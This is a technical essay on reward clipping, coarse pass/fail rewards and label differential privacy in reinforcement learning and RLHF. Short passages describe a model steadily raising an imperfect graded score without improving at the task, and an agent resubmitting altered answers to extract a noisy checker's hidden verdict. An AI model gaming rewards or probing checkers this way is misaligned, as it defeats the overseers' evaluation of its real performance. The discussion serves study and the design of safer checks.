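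Clipping of this kind keeps the sign and timing of each reward but removes its size. According to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a dot in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points and a cherry 100. A ghost can be worth up to 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, the clipped reward can only be −1, 0 or 1, and *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) treats it as a three-valued signal. The clipped reward carries at most 1.6 bits per step, and much less in games where most steps earn nothing.

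Clipping can change which policy is best because it discards the sizes of rewards. If one route brings a single reward of 10 and another brings three rewards of 1, the first is worth more in the actual game (10 against 3) but less after clipping (1 against 3). *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the effect as optimizing how often rewards arrive rather than their sum. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of bowling with a single throw. Knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward as knocking down all ten, so an agent has no reason to aim well.

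*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable. An agent that receives the same signal for 1 point and for 1,000 points can't tell from that signal how many points the game awarded, even though the two rewards may result from very different situations.

Clipping nevertheless works well in many Atari games, because a player who scores often usually scores highly. In a comparison in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), it produced a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives, but the comparison was not entirely clean because the other agents also learned partly from clipped rewards. Counting rewards is a sensible substitute for adding them up when most rewards are similarly important, but there is no reason to expect rewards in other tasks to be so.

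### Recovering the size of rewards

Two later methods keep training stable without discarding the sizes of rewards. Pop-Art, introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues, rescales the values the network must predict to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The network outputs a rescaled estimate g, and the actual estimate is σg + μ, where μ and σ are the current mean and standard deviation of the original values.

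Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the actual estimates stay the same. For example, if σ rises from 1 to 10 while μ stays at 0, a rescaled estimate of 5 becomes 0.5, but the actual estimate is still 5. Without this adjustment, one unusually large reward would shift the network's estimates for every situation in the game.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports how much this helps a single agent that learns all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. The median scores below use a scale where random play is 0% and average human play is 100%.

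| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | just under 60% | close to 0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

The IMPALA agent could barely learn from unclipped rewards without rescaling, but with Pop-Art it learned from them almost as well as from clipped ones. It scored slightly higher with clipping, which fits the view that counting rewards, rather than adding up their sizes, suits many of these games.

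Pohlen and colleagues instead compress the estimates of total future reward with the function

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01z$$

This turns 1 into about 0.4 and 1,000 into about 41. To update an estimate, the agent reverses the compression on its estimate of later rewards, adds the new reward and compresses the total again. This method, called the transformed Bellman operator, ranks the two routes correctly because it compresses totals rather than individual rewards. The reward of 10 becomes 2.4, and the three rewards of 1 together become about 1.0.

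Pohlen and colleagues prove that the method leaves the best policy unchanged when actions have predictable results. When results depend on chance, the method can make an agent too cautious. A gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability is worth 50 on average, but its average compressed value is only 5.0. A guaranteed reward of 40 has a compressed value of 5.8, so the agent would choose it over the gamble.

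The full system outperformed an average human in 40 of 42 games. It also learned from expert demonstrations, planned further ahead and used a deeper network, so this result doesn't show how much the new operator contributed. With a smaller network, the system's median score was 339%, lower than the 421% of the system it was based on.

De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) tested this more directly in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an A3C agent on six games, either with clipped rewards or with raw rewards and the transformed operator. They then repeated both versions with networks that had first learned to predict a non-expert human's moves. The table gives the best average score over four runs.

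| Game | Clipped | Raw | Clipped, pre-trained | Raw, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,398 | 7,501 | 5,201 | 8,566 |
| Breakout | 414 | 405 | 428 | 419 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,052 | 2,172 | 2,515 | 3,539 |
| Name This Game | 5,942 | 7,276 | 5,953 | 7,869 |
| Pong | 19.9 | 19.8 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Space Invaders | 833 | 975 | 953 | 1,081 |

De la Cruz and colleagues claim that, without pre-training, raw rewards improved scores in five of the six games, but their results show gains in only four, with none in Breakout. The gain in Ms. Pac-Man is small compared with the variation between runs. It becomes much larger with pre-training, perhaps because the human player went after edible ghosts, which earn more than dots under raw rewards but the same under clipping. Pong's rewards are already −1, 0 or 1, so clipping has no effect. The transformed operator shrinks them, which seems to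 have slowed learning.

Compression later became more common than Pop-Art for handling unclipped Atari rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compression performed significantly better and that several large agents adopted it, including Agent57, the leading agent of the time.

Both methods preserve the information that clipping removes. Anyone who knows Pop-Art's μ and σ can undo the rescaling, and the compression function h has an exact inverse. Since training no longer needs clipping for stability, a designer can decide whether clipping rewards to hide their size is worth the loss in performance. In Atari, clipping wouldn't hide their size, because most games show the running score on the screen and the agents learn from screen images.

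### When clipping removes noise

Clipping can improve learning if the part it removes is mostly error. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines agents whose rewards come from a second model that is still being trained. In one task, an agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit, while a classifier learns to recognise the digit from what the window shows. The agent's reward depends on the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit, so the rewards are unreliable early in training, when the classifier is unreliable.

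With ten possible digits, a classifier that has seen nothing useful should give each a probability of 0.1. The simplest reward is the probability the classifier gives the correct digit, minus 0.1. If that probability is 0.04, the reward is −0.06. Useful evidence should usually raise the probability of the correct digit, so a negative reward probably reflects the classifier's inexperience rather than a bad move by the agent. Li and colleagues replace negative rewards with 0.

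They compared this reward with a logarithmic reward, also clipped at 0, and with a reward of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. The clipped linear reward led to faster learning and better final results in digit recognition and in a task where a robot counted partly hidden objects. It also did much better when an agent had to learn up to 128 distinguishable skills.

To find out why, they replaced the classifier in the digit task, which was still learning, with one that was already trained. All three rewards then performed about equally well, including the one that could only be 0 or 1. So the coarse reward was good enough when the classifier was reliable, and the clipped linear reward had done better because noise affected it less.

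Clipping probably accounts for only part of this advantage. The logarithmic reward was also clipped, so the linear reward's lead over it must come from the difference in shape. A logarithm exaggerates errors in small probabilities. In separate tests, Li and colleagues found that clipping usually gave results similar to or better than those without it. This supports clipping values known to be unreliable, but not accurate rewards such as game scores.

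### Coarse rewards for language models

Many language models now learn from coarse rewards, because a checker marks a mathematical answer simply as pass or fail. The main practical difficulty with such rewards is that all the answers to a prompt may get the same one. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so if the rewards are all equal, the model learns nothing from that group.

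With a pass-or-fail reward, eight answers and a probability p of passing, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

If a model makes eight independent attempts at a task with a pass/fail reward, the chance that all eight receive the same reward is below 1% when the model passes half the time, but 92% when it passes 1% of the time. A binary reward is therefore least informative when a task is very hard or very easy for the model. A graded reward, which gives partial credit, can still distinguish between wrong answers.

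*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes an extreme example, in which small models were trained to name the category a word belongs to. The binary reward required an exact match, while the graded reward measured how close the answer was in meaning to that of a larger "parent" model. Over 100,000 attempts, the average graded reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The binary reward stayed at almost zero because the model hardly ever produced an exact match, which left it with almost nothing to learn from. The two scales aren't comparable, so these figures don't show how many more correct answers the graded reward produced.

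The difference is much smaller for models that already succeed some of the time. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares binary and graded rewards for training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using tools. The binary reward required an exact answer, and the graded reward gave partial credit for matching words. When tested on exact answers across five benchmarks, the model averaged 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with the graded one. Partial credit raised scores on two benchmarks of multi-step questions, from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue. Since the overall average barely changed, the average score on the other three benchmarks must have fallen.

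In *R3S* (2026), a binary reward worked slightly better than a graded one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to translate math problems from English, and the reward depended on whether a solver could still answer them. The binary reward required at least one correct solution. The graded reward gave full credit if the solver's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on the English original, and half credit if it was lower but above zero. Average accuracy on non-English problems was 47.4% with the binary reward and 46.8% with the graded one.

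The proposed explanation is that a few attempts at a problem are enough to show whether it can be solved but not to measure accuracy reliably, so the extra level added mostly noise. The gap of 0.6 percentage points is too small to prove this, but the explanation fits the results of Li and colleagues.

Some training runs use more than two reward levels, but only a few. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes training on math problems in which a correct answer in the required format earned 1, a wrong answer in that format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. The middle level lets a model learn the format even when all its answers are wrong. Once the model always uses the format, only two levels, 1 and −0.5, still occur.

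A graded reward can also help a model exploit flaws in the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from language-model training, warns that if a graded score only approximates the goal, a model can steadily raise it without getting better at the task. One example is a search agent rewarded for word overlap. The collection recommends graded rewards when the score measures the goal itself, and considers pass-or-fail rewards adequate when the task has only two outcomes and the model sometimes succeeds.

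A score with many levels gives a model more information about how the scoring works, including its mistakes. Coarser rewards should therefore make some of these mistakes harder to find by gradual improvement. They don't protect against a checker that passes bad answers outright.

These language-model experiments used small models and specific tasks, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. They do suggest that reducing a reward to one bit lowers final performance only slightly if the model passes some attempts and fails others, but can prevent learning altogether if success is very rare.

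### What coarse rewards guarantee

A reward with k possible values reveals at most log₂ k bits, but this limit applies to each reward separately, so the total can keep growing. One-bit rewards alone therefore give an objective very little protection. In the earlier example of a 20-bit objective, 27 pass-or-fail labels without noise are enough to identify the objective with 99% confidence, compared with about 320 labels with local noise at ε = 1.

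Fixed rounding has one advantage over noise. If two objectives give the same rounded reward for every possible answer, no number of labels can distinguish them. For example, a version of Ms. Pac-Man that gave 10 points for a ghost instead of 1,600 would produce the same clipped rewards. Noise only obscures such a difference, because it averages out over enough labels. The protection lasts only while the rounding rule stays fixed and the unrounded rewards don't reach the system by another route. The system also can't act on the hidden difference, so rounding is useful only for hiding details that the task doesn't require.

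Rounding by a fixed rule does not provide differential privacy. With a threshold at 0.5, changing a score from 0.49 to 0.51 always changes the rounded reward from 0 to 1, so the rule does not satisfy the definition for any finite ε. Clipping doesn't provide differential privacy either, and only limits how much noise private training has to add.

Random rounding comes closer but fails at the ends of the scale. A score of 0 never produces a report of 1, so anyone who sees a 1 knows that the score wasn't 0. One solution is to squeeze all scores into the range from 0.27 to 0.73 before rounding them at random. Every score can then produce either report, and neither report is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one score as under another, which corresponds to ε = 1. The learner can correct for the squeezing when it averages the reports, but it needs nearly five times as many reports to estimate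 a score near the middle of the scale as accurately as it could without squeezing. Rounding the original scores at random and then flipping each result with 27% probability has the same effect.

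## Flipping labels at random

Randomized response, which flips yes-or-no labels at random, comes from survey research of the 1960s and is older than differential privacy. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version with two coin tosses. An interviewer asks, "Are you a member of the Communist party?" The respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, the respondent tosses again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second toss.

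The answer is true 75% of the time, so any respondent can plausibly attribute a "yes" to the coins. The interviewer can still estimate the share of members. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30%. Raters can randomize a pass-or-fail verdict, or a choice between two answers, in the same way.

### Flip rates and signal strength

Let f be the probability of flipping a label. A report of "pass" then has probability 1 − f if the true label is a pass, and f if it is a fail. Differential privacy allows the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second. The least noise that meets this condition makes the ratio exactly e^ε:

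$$\frac{1-f}{f} = e^{\varepsilon} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The two-coin survey has f = 0.25 and a ratio of 3, so its ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Recent work on private RLHF, such as *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), still uses this mechanism.

The strength of the remaining signal is the chance that a true pass produces a report of "pass", minus the chance that a true fail does. This difference is known as Youden's index, J:

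$$J = (1-f) - f = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

It is 1 without noise and 0 if the reports are pure coin tosses. Suppose a source prefers answer A to answer B with probability p. The probability that a report favours A is then

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + J\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping therefore shrinks the preference's distance from 50% by the factor J. A learner who knows the flip rate can undo this by dividing by J, but that also magnifies the random error in the average. This error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so recovering the original accuracy takes about 1/J² times as many labels.

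| ε | Labels flipped | J | Most information per label | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.91 | 0.72 bits | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.46 | 0.16 bits | 4.7 times |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.002 bits | 400 times |

The last column applies to weak preferences, where the labels are close to coin tosses even before the flips. When the preference is strong, the true labels vary little and the flips cause most of the scatter, so flipping increases the number of labels needed by a larger factor. At ε = 1, measuring a 90% preference takes about 11 times as many labels as it would without the flips.

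### A taste for short answers

Suppose a reward source prefers the shorter of two answers 70% of the time. An observer wants to tell this apart from the opposite taste, in which the shorter answer wins only 30% of the time. The observer goes by whichever kind of answer wins more often, and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. Under the normal approximation, the number of comparisons this takes is

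$$n = 1.645^2 \times \frac{q(1-q)}{\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

Without flips, q is 0.7 and the observer needs 15 comparisons. At ε = 1, q falls to 0.592 and the observer needs 77. At ε = 0.1, q is 0.510 and the observer needs about 6,800.

A privacy budget of 0.1 hides a single label almost perfectly, but 10,000 comparisons with labels randomly flipped at the rate this budget sets are more than enough to reveal the taste. Together, 6,800 such reports can carry up to 12 bits, and the direction of the taste is only 1 bit.

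An observer who knows the taste can also guess many of the labels. Guessing "the shorter one" every time is right for 70% of the comparisons, without looking at any reports. At ε = 0.1, the report on a comparison moves the probability that the shorter one was preferred from 70% to either 72% or 68%, so it never changes the best guess. At ε = 1, following the report is right 73% of the time, 3 percentage points better than following the taste.

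Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, examine this pattern in machine learning generally. An attacker can often recover the private labels with high accuracy by applying a model trained with label differential privacy to the public part of the training data. They argue that this is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits the attacker's advantage over someone who predicts each label from the best possible general rule. At ε = 0 the advantage is zero. In the short-answer example, it is 3 points at ε = 1 and nothing at ε = 0.1.

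This matters more when one person gave all 6,800 labels, because the taste is then that person's own and a combined budget of 680 does nothing to protect it. If 6,800 people each gave one label, the taste belongs to the group.

### Estimating rewards from flipped comparisons

A trainer who ignores the flips will underestimate how much better one answer is than another. At ε = 1, a 70% preference looks like a 59% preference, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two rewards shrinks from 0.85 to 0.37. No gap can look larger than ε, because even if raters are unanimous, only a fraction e^ε/(1+e^ε) of the reports will agree with them, which corresponds to a gap of ε.

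Chowdhury and colleagues ask how accurately a trainer who knows the flip rate can estimate the objective θ*, a list of d weights, from n comparisons. They begin with a limit that applies to every method that sees only locally private labels, whether or not it uses flips. The expected squared error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\, n}$$

The term d/n is the error that remains without any privacy, because the data are limited and raters are inconsistent. The other term is the error that privacy adds. The proof constructs a large set of candidate objectives that are far apart, then shows that n private reports contain too little information to identify the right one. At ε = 0.1, the privacy term is about 90 times d/n. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it shows how quickly the added error grows, but not how many labels a particular project would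 need.

The usual way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The obvious adaptation builds the flips into the model, so that it predicts q instead of p. Chowdhury and colleagues can guarantee the accuracy of this estimator only if ε exceeds a threshold, which rises with the largest rewards the model allows.

The difficulty comes from labels that contradict a confident prediction. In ordinary training, such a label adds a penalty that keeps growing with the model's confidence, and this pulls the weights back. With flips built in, the model gives every label a probability of at least f, so the penalty levels off, as if the label were a flip. Where it levels off, the loss curves downwards instead of upwards, so the total loss may be nearly flat or have several low points.

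For a single comparison, the loss curves upwards for both possible labels only if ε is more than twice the gap between the rewards. If raters prefer some answers by 95 to 5, the gap is about 3, so ε has to be above 6. That means flipping fewer than one label in 400, which is hardly any protection. The proof needs this threshold, but the estimator may still work below it, because with plenty of data the average loss curves upwards near the true weights at any ε above zero.

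Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the threshold with a corrected loss. It has an especially simple form in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025). Let z be 1 if the report favours answer A and 0 if it favours B. The learner keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and replaces z with

$$\hat z = \frac{z - f}{J}$$

At ε = 1, a report of 1 becomes 1.58 and a report of 0 becomes −0.58. The average over the possible flips is 0.73 × 1.58 − 0.27 × 0.58 = 1 if the true label is 1, and 0 if the true label is 0. Because the ordinary loss is linear in the label, the expected value of the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. The curvature of the corrected loss doesn't depend on the labels, so it keeps the bowl shape of the ordinary loss at every ε.

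The price is extra noise. At ε = 0.1 the two possible values are 10.5 and −9.5, so each report pushes the weights hard, nearly as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. Only over many comparisons do the errors cancel. The guaranteed error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

This again means 1/J² times as much data. It matches the lower limit up to a constant that grows exponentially with the largest reward, so the guarantee is weaker when raters have very strong preferences. Zhou and colleagues note that nearly all theoretical results on RLHF share this weakness, so privacy isn't the cause.

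The method extends to raters who pick the best of K answers. The rater reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise names one of the other answers at random. At ε = 1, the true choice survives 73% of the time with two answers, 48% with four and 23% with ten. The factor 1/J in the error becomes

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

which is 2.2, 3.3 and 6.8 in these three cases. A choice among ten answers also says more about a rater's preferences to begin with, so this factor alone doesn't settle which format is best.

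### Letting the learner add the noise

Chowdhury and colleagues also study the central model, where the learner sees the true labels. Their method adds a single random term to the loss before minimizing it. The term tilts the loss slightly in a random direction, which moves its lowest point a little.

Central noise adds much less error than local noise because it enters once instead of n times. Ignoring constants and the number of features, the extra error is about 1/(εn), compared with 1/(ε√n) for local noise at small ε. With 10,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1, the extra error is about 0.001 for central noise and 0.1 for local noise, while the ordinary error from limited data is about 0.01. As the dataset grows, the error from central noise becomes negligible relative to the ordinary error, whereas local noise multiplies the ordinary error by the same factor at any dataset size.

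The short-answer example shows the same difference. Suppose the learner counts the votes for shorter answers and publishes the count with Laplace noise of width 1/ε. An observer who sees only this count needs the following number of comparisons to identify the taste with a 5% chance of error.

| ε | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 | 77 | 21 |
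| 0.1 | 6,800 | about 120 |

The methods in both columns give a single label the same formal protection. Central noise is clearly better for a company that wants an accurate reward model, provided raters trust the company with their true labels, but it is much worse for anyone hoping to conceal the taste.

Chowdhury and colleagues checked their results on simulated data. They drew the true weights and the features of the answers at random, using 3, 5 or 10 features and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and repeated each sample size 100 times. They compared a non-private estimator with the local and central ones at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Every estimator's error fell with more data. The non-private estimator had the smallest error and the local one had the largest.

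The theory predicts this order, but the test was easy. The artificial raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real people don't, and the simulation estimated the reward without training a policy on it. Chowdhury and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

A trainer who only wants to know which answer is best may lose even less. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, add Gaussian noise to the share of comparisons that each answer wins against another. If m is the number of times raters compared that pair, the noise has a standard deviation of

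$$\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon m}$$

The algorithm clips the noisy shares to a plausible range, converts them into reward gaps, and combines the gaps to choose an answer for each prompt. With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 comparisons of a pair, the noise is about 0.01, less than the sampling error of 0.016. With ten comparisons, the noise is 0.97, nearly the whole range of a share. The method therefore suits a fixed set of answers that many people compare. It offers little for a pair with few votes unless other pairs provide evidence about the same features.

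Chen and Tan prove that the expected loss from choosing wrong answers falls exponentially as the dataset grows. Beyond a certain dataset size, privacy no longer changes the order of the exponent, which is why they call it "free". That size depends on the problem and can be very large if raters rarely compared some of the relevant pairs. Privacy is free in this sense only because the algorithm isn't designed to hide which answers people prefer.

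### Flips in language-model training

Zhou and colleagues extend the analysis from the reward estimate to the final policy. They show that the factor 1/J also applies to the reward that RLHF and DPO policies lose, assuming simplified, linear models of rewards and policies. Their corrected DPO loss is equivalent to an existing method, rDPO, which a standard training library already includes, so a trainer only has to enter the flip rate.

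They tested it on GPT2-large, a small, old language model. GPT-4o generated 1,697 financial questions, each with a high-risk and a low-risk answer, and the low-risk answer was always the preferred one. This preference stands for something a real client might want to keep private. They first trained the model on the preferred answers, then flipped the labels at random and trained it further with either plain DPO or rDPO. Another language model judged how often the result beat the model from the first round.

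| ε | rDPO | Plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.0% ± 4.7 | 55.4% ± 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 65.8% ± 5.6 | 60.4% ± 3.0 |

The corrected loss did better at both budgets, but the differences are about as large as the variation between the five runs. The first round used the true labels without noise, so the quoted ε covers only the second round.

Training still achieved something at ε = 0.1, even with 47.5% of the labels flipped. Every true label in this dataset ranks low risk above high. By the earlier formula, about 1,100 reports are enough to identify a preference that consistent, and the training set had about 1,440. The result fits the idea that flips hide the individual labels but leave a shared objective exposed.

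Zhou and colleagues also consider falsified labels, whose effect depends on whether the falsification happens before or after the random flips. If an attacker changes 1% of the true labels, the estimated preference shifts by at most 1 percentage point, because the flips shrink the change and the correction restores it. If the attacker changes 1% of the reports after the flips, the correction still multiplies the change by 1/J, even though nothing has shrunk it. At ε = 0.1, the shift can then reach 20 points, enough to make a 70% preference look like an even split.

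In the financial test, with 10% of labels falsified, rDPO's win rate at ε = 1 was 69.6% when the falsification came before the flips and 65.4% when it came after. At ε = 0.5, the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. The gap widens as ε falls, as the theory predicts, although five runs are too few to measure it well. Under local privacy, raters flip their own labels and the collector can't check whether a report came from an honest flip, so a dishonest rater can skip the flip and submit whatever report does the most damage.

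### Fresh flips and stored flips

The calculations so far assume one report per judgement. If the reward source reports the same judgement again with a fresh flip, the noise starts to average out. In an example from Erlingsson and colleagues, a person answers the same two-coin survey question 100 times, tossing new coins each time, and says "yes" 75 times. The odds that the true answer is "no" are then about 1 in 10²⁴.

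The remedy is to draw the flip once, store the result, and return that result every time. Later reports then reveal nothing new, so the budget stays at ε. At ε = 1, an observer who starts with even odds can never be more than 73% sure of the judgement, whereas with fresh flips they could infer it with 95% accuracy from 11 reports.

RAPPOR, which Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, applies fresh random flips to the stored answers before each report, because a fixed set of answers could be used to track a user. Averaging many reports can remove the noise from these later flips, but it reveals only the stored answer, which is itself noisy. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) describes several newer systems that also use stored answers to keep averaging from revealing the true answers.

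Reward training software often goes through a dataset several times. If it flips the labels once and saves them, the extra passes reveal nothing more about the true labels. But if it keeps the true labels and flips them anew each time it reads them, ten passes at ε = 1 use a total privacy budget of ε = 10. Anyone who can see what the learner receives could then work out most of the true labels.

An automatic checker with random errors has the same problem, because an agent can submit one answer many times. At ε = 0.1, about 1,100 submissions would reveal the true verdict with 95% accuracy. The checker could prevent this by storing its verdict on each answer, or by computing the flip from the answer and a secret key, so that identical answers always get the same flip. An agent could get around either measure by changing a comma, since the altered answer would get a separate flip. To prevent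 that, the checker would have to recognise equivalent answers, which is hard in ordinary language.

Stored flips also protect less when the true value changes predictably. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of a person who reports their age in days every day. Each true value is new, so each report needs a new flip, and together the reports reveal the date of birth. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) covers the milder case of usage statistics collected over long periods. Its guarantees are strongest for users whose behaviour stays roughly the same or varies among a few values.

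A rater's comparisons are like the daily reports of age. Each comparison involves a different pair of answers and so needs its own flip, but all of them reflect the same taste. Storing the flips stops anyone from learning more about one comparison by asking about it again. It doesn't hide the source's preference for short answers, because the 6,800 reports that reveal this preference at ε = 0.1 each come from a different comparison.

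## What privacy costs an agent that learns by trial and error

A trainer with a fixed set of comparisons can add noise once and release a single reward model. An agent that learns by trial and error acts after each reward, and each action depends on the rewards before it. Anyone who observes its actions therefore sees a long series of outputs computed from private data.

Suppose a clinic's software chooses between two drugs, repeating a drug after a success and switching after a failure. A patient who knows what the previous patient took can tell from their own prescription whether that drug worked. Better rules average over many patients, which reduces this leak but doesn't remove it. Noise also does more harm here than in a fixed dataset, because a wrong estimate changes which action the agent tries next, and therefore what data it learns from.

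### Why ordinary differential privacy rules out personal service

Many services face a contextual bandit problem, in which each user arrives with a context and the best action depends on it. In an online shop, the context might be a visitor's search words and past purchases, the action a suggested product, and the reward a sale. Shariff and Sheffet (2018) prove in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* that under ordinary central differential privacy, with ε below ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ below 0.25, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of users, so the agent keeps making mistakes at a steady rate however much data it collects.

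The cause is the definition of privacy rather than any difficulty in learning. Suppose half of the visitors want tea, half want coffee, and the shop can suggest one or the other. Ordinary differential privacy counts every suggestion as a public output. Changing one visitor's context from tea to coffee may therefore barely change the suggestion to that same visitor. From the definition, the average probability p of a correct suggestion satisfies

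$$p \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, p is at most 62%, so the shop would get at least 38% of its suggestions wrong even if it had known from the start what each kind of visitor wants. A larger budget lowers this minimum error rate (to about 5% at ε = 3), but at any fixed budget it stays above zero.

Without contexts, ordinary differential privacy adds a tolerable amount of regret. Shariff and Sheffet show that in a plain bandit problem with k options and n rounds, a private agent's regret must be at least on the order of k log(n)/ε. Each reward is a record, and differential privacy requires a few records to have little effect, so the agent has to try an option often enough for the results to change its choices.

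Even without privacy, an agent needs many trials to tell similar options apart. If each inferior option is worse by Δ, the regret is at least of the order of k log(n)/Δ. Ignoring constants, the privacy limit is therefore larger than this only if ε is smaller than Δ. *Differentially Private Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with infinitely many actions but no changing contexts. Its algorithms have a regret of about √T + 1/ε after T rounds, and the privacy term, 1/ε, doesn't grow with T.

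### Protecting each user from all the others

Joint differential privacy avoids the impossibility result by leaving the actions chosen for a user out of that user's guarantee, so the shop can suggest tea to a tea drinker. The tea drinker's context and purchase stay protected even if all the other users pool what they saw, provided the tea drinker keeps the suggestion private.

*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea from single choices to episodes of several steps, with a new user in each episode. It also closes a loophole in Shariff and Sheffet's definition, which covers only what later users see. That definition would allow an agent to draw one random number at the start and add it to every running total it publishes. Suppose the number is 3.2 and the true total is 40. The user before the target sees 43.2. The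 target adds 1 and the next user adds 0, so the next user sees 44.2. If these two users share what they saw, they can subtract 43.2 from 44.2, which cancels the noise and reveals the target's 1. Vietri and colleagues therefore require protection against earlier and later users working together.

The usual solution is to group episodes into blocks and add separate noise to each block's total. The total for seven episodes, for example, is the sum of the noisy totals for episodes 1 to 4, episodes 5 and 6, and episode 7. The blocks form a binary tree in which block length doubles from one level to the next, so a million episodes need about 20 levels. Each user's data enters one block per level, and each running total combines at most about 20 noisy numbers instead of a million.

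Vietri and colleagues' algorithm, PUCB, uses such totals. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes.

1. For every combination of state, action and step, the agent counts how often users have been there, adds up their rewards, and counts which state came next. A problem with 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps needs 1,920 of these counters.
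2. The agent adds tree noise to each counter with a budget of ε/(3H). One user can affect at most H of the visit counters, so together they use ε/3. The reward counters and the next-state counters use another ε/3 each.
3. Before each episode, the agent estimates average rewards and the chances of each next state from the noisy counters. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates the total reward that each action should bring.
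4. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action. If the noisy visit count ñ is less than twice the error E that the noise could cause, the bonus is H, the largest total reward possible. Otherwise it is

$$(H+1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\beta)}{\tilde n - E}} + (1+SH)\left(\frac{3E}{\tilde n}+\frac{2E^2}{\tilde n^2}\right)$$

5. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest total, including the bonus, and then updates the counters.

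The bonus makes the agent optimistic about actions it knows little about, so it keeps trying them until the evidence is good enough. The square-root term covers ordinary sampling error, where β is a small allowed chance of failure, and the other term covers the privacy noise. Between 100 and 10,000 visits, the sampling term shrinks about tenfold and the privacy term at least a hundredfold, assuming E is small enough for the formula to apply. Over a long run, sampling error therefore causes most of the agent's lost reward, as it would without privacy.

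The privacy proof treats the agent's whole plan as a billboard that could be posted publicly before each episode, so that each user could look up their own state. The plan depends on earlier users only through the noisy counters, so it reveals little about any of them. A user who returns for ten episodes has a group privacy budget of 10ε.

The agent could also publish the counters themselves under the same guarantee. After enough episodes, they would show the average reward for every state and action the agent visits often. PUCB can therefore hide one user's rewards while revealing the objective that users share.

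In *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, Chowdhury and Zhou (2021) found a gap in PUCB's regret analysis, which treats noisy estimates as true values. They believe the main term of the regret bound should be larger by a factor of √S, and designed an algorithm that avoids this factor.

*Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) removed a further factor of √H from the regret bound. Its bonus depends on how much later rewards vary, whereas earlier bonuses assumed the worst case. To calculate that variation, Qiao and Wang adjust the noisy counts so that the estimated probabilities of the next states are never negative and add up to 1. The main term of the bound then matches the best possible regret without privacy.

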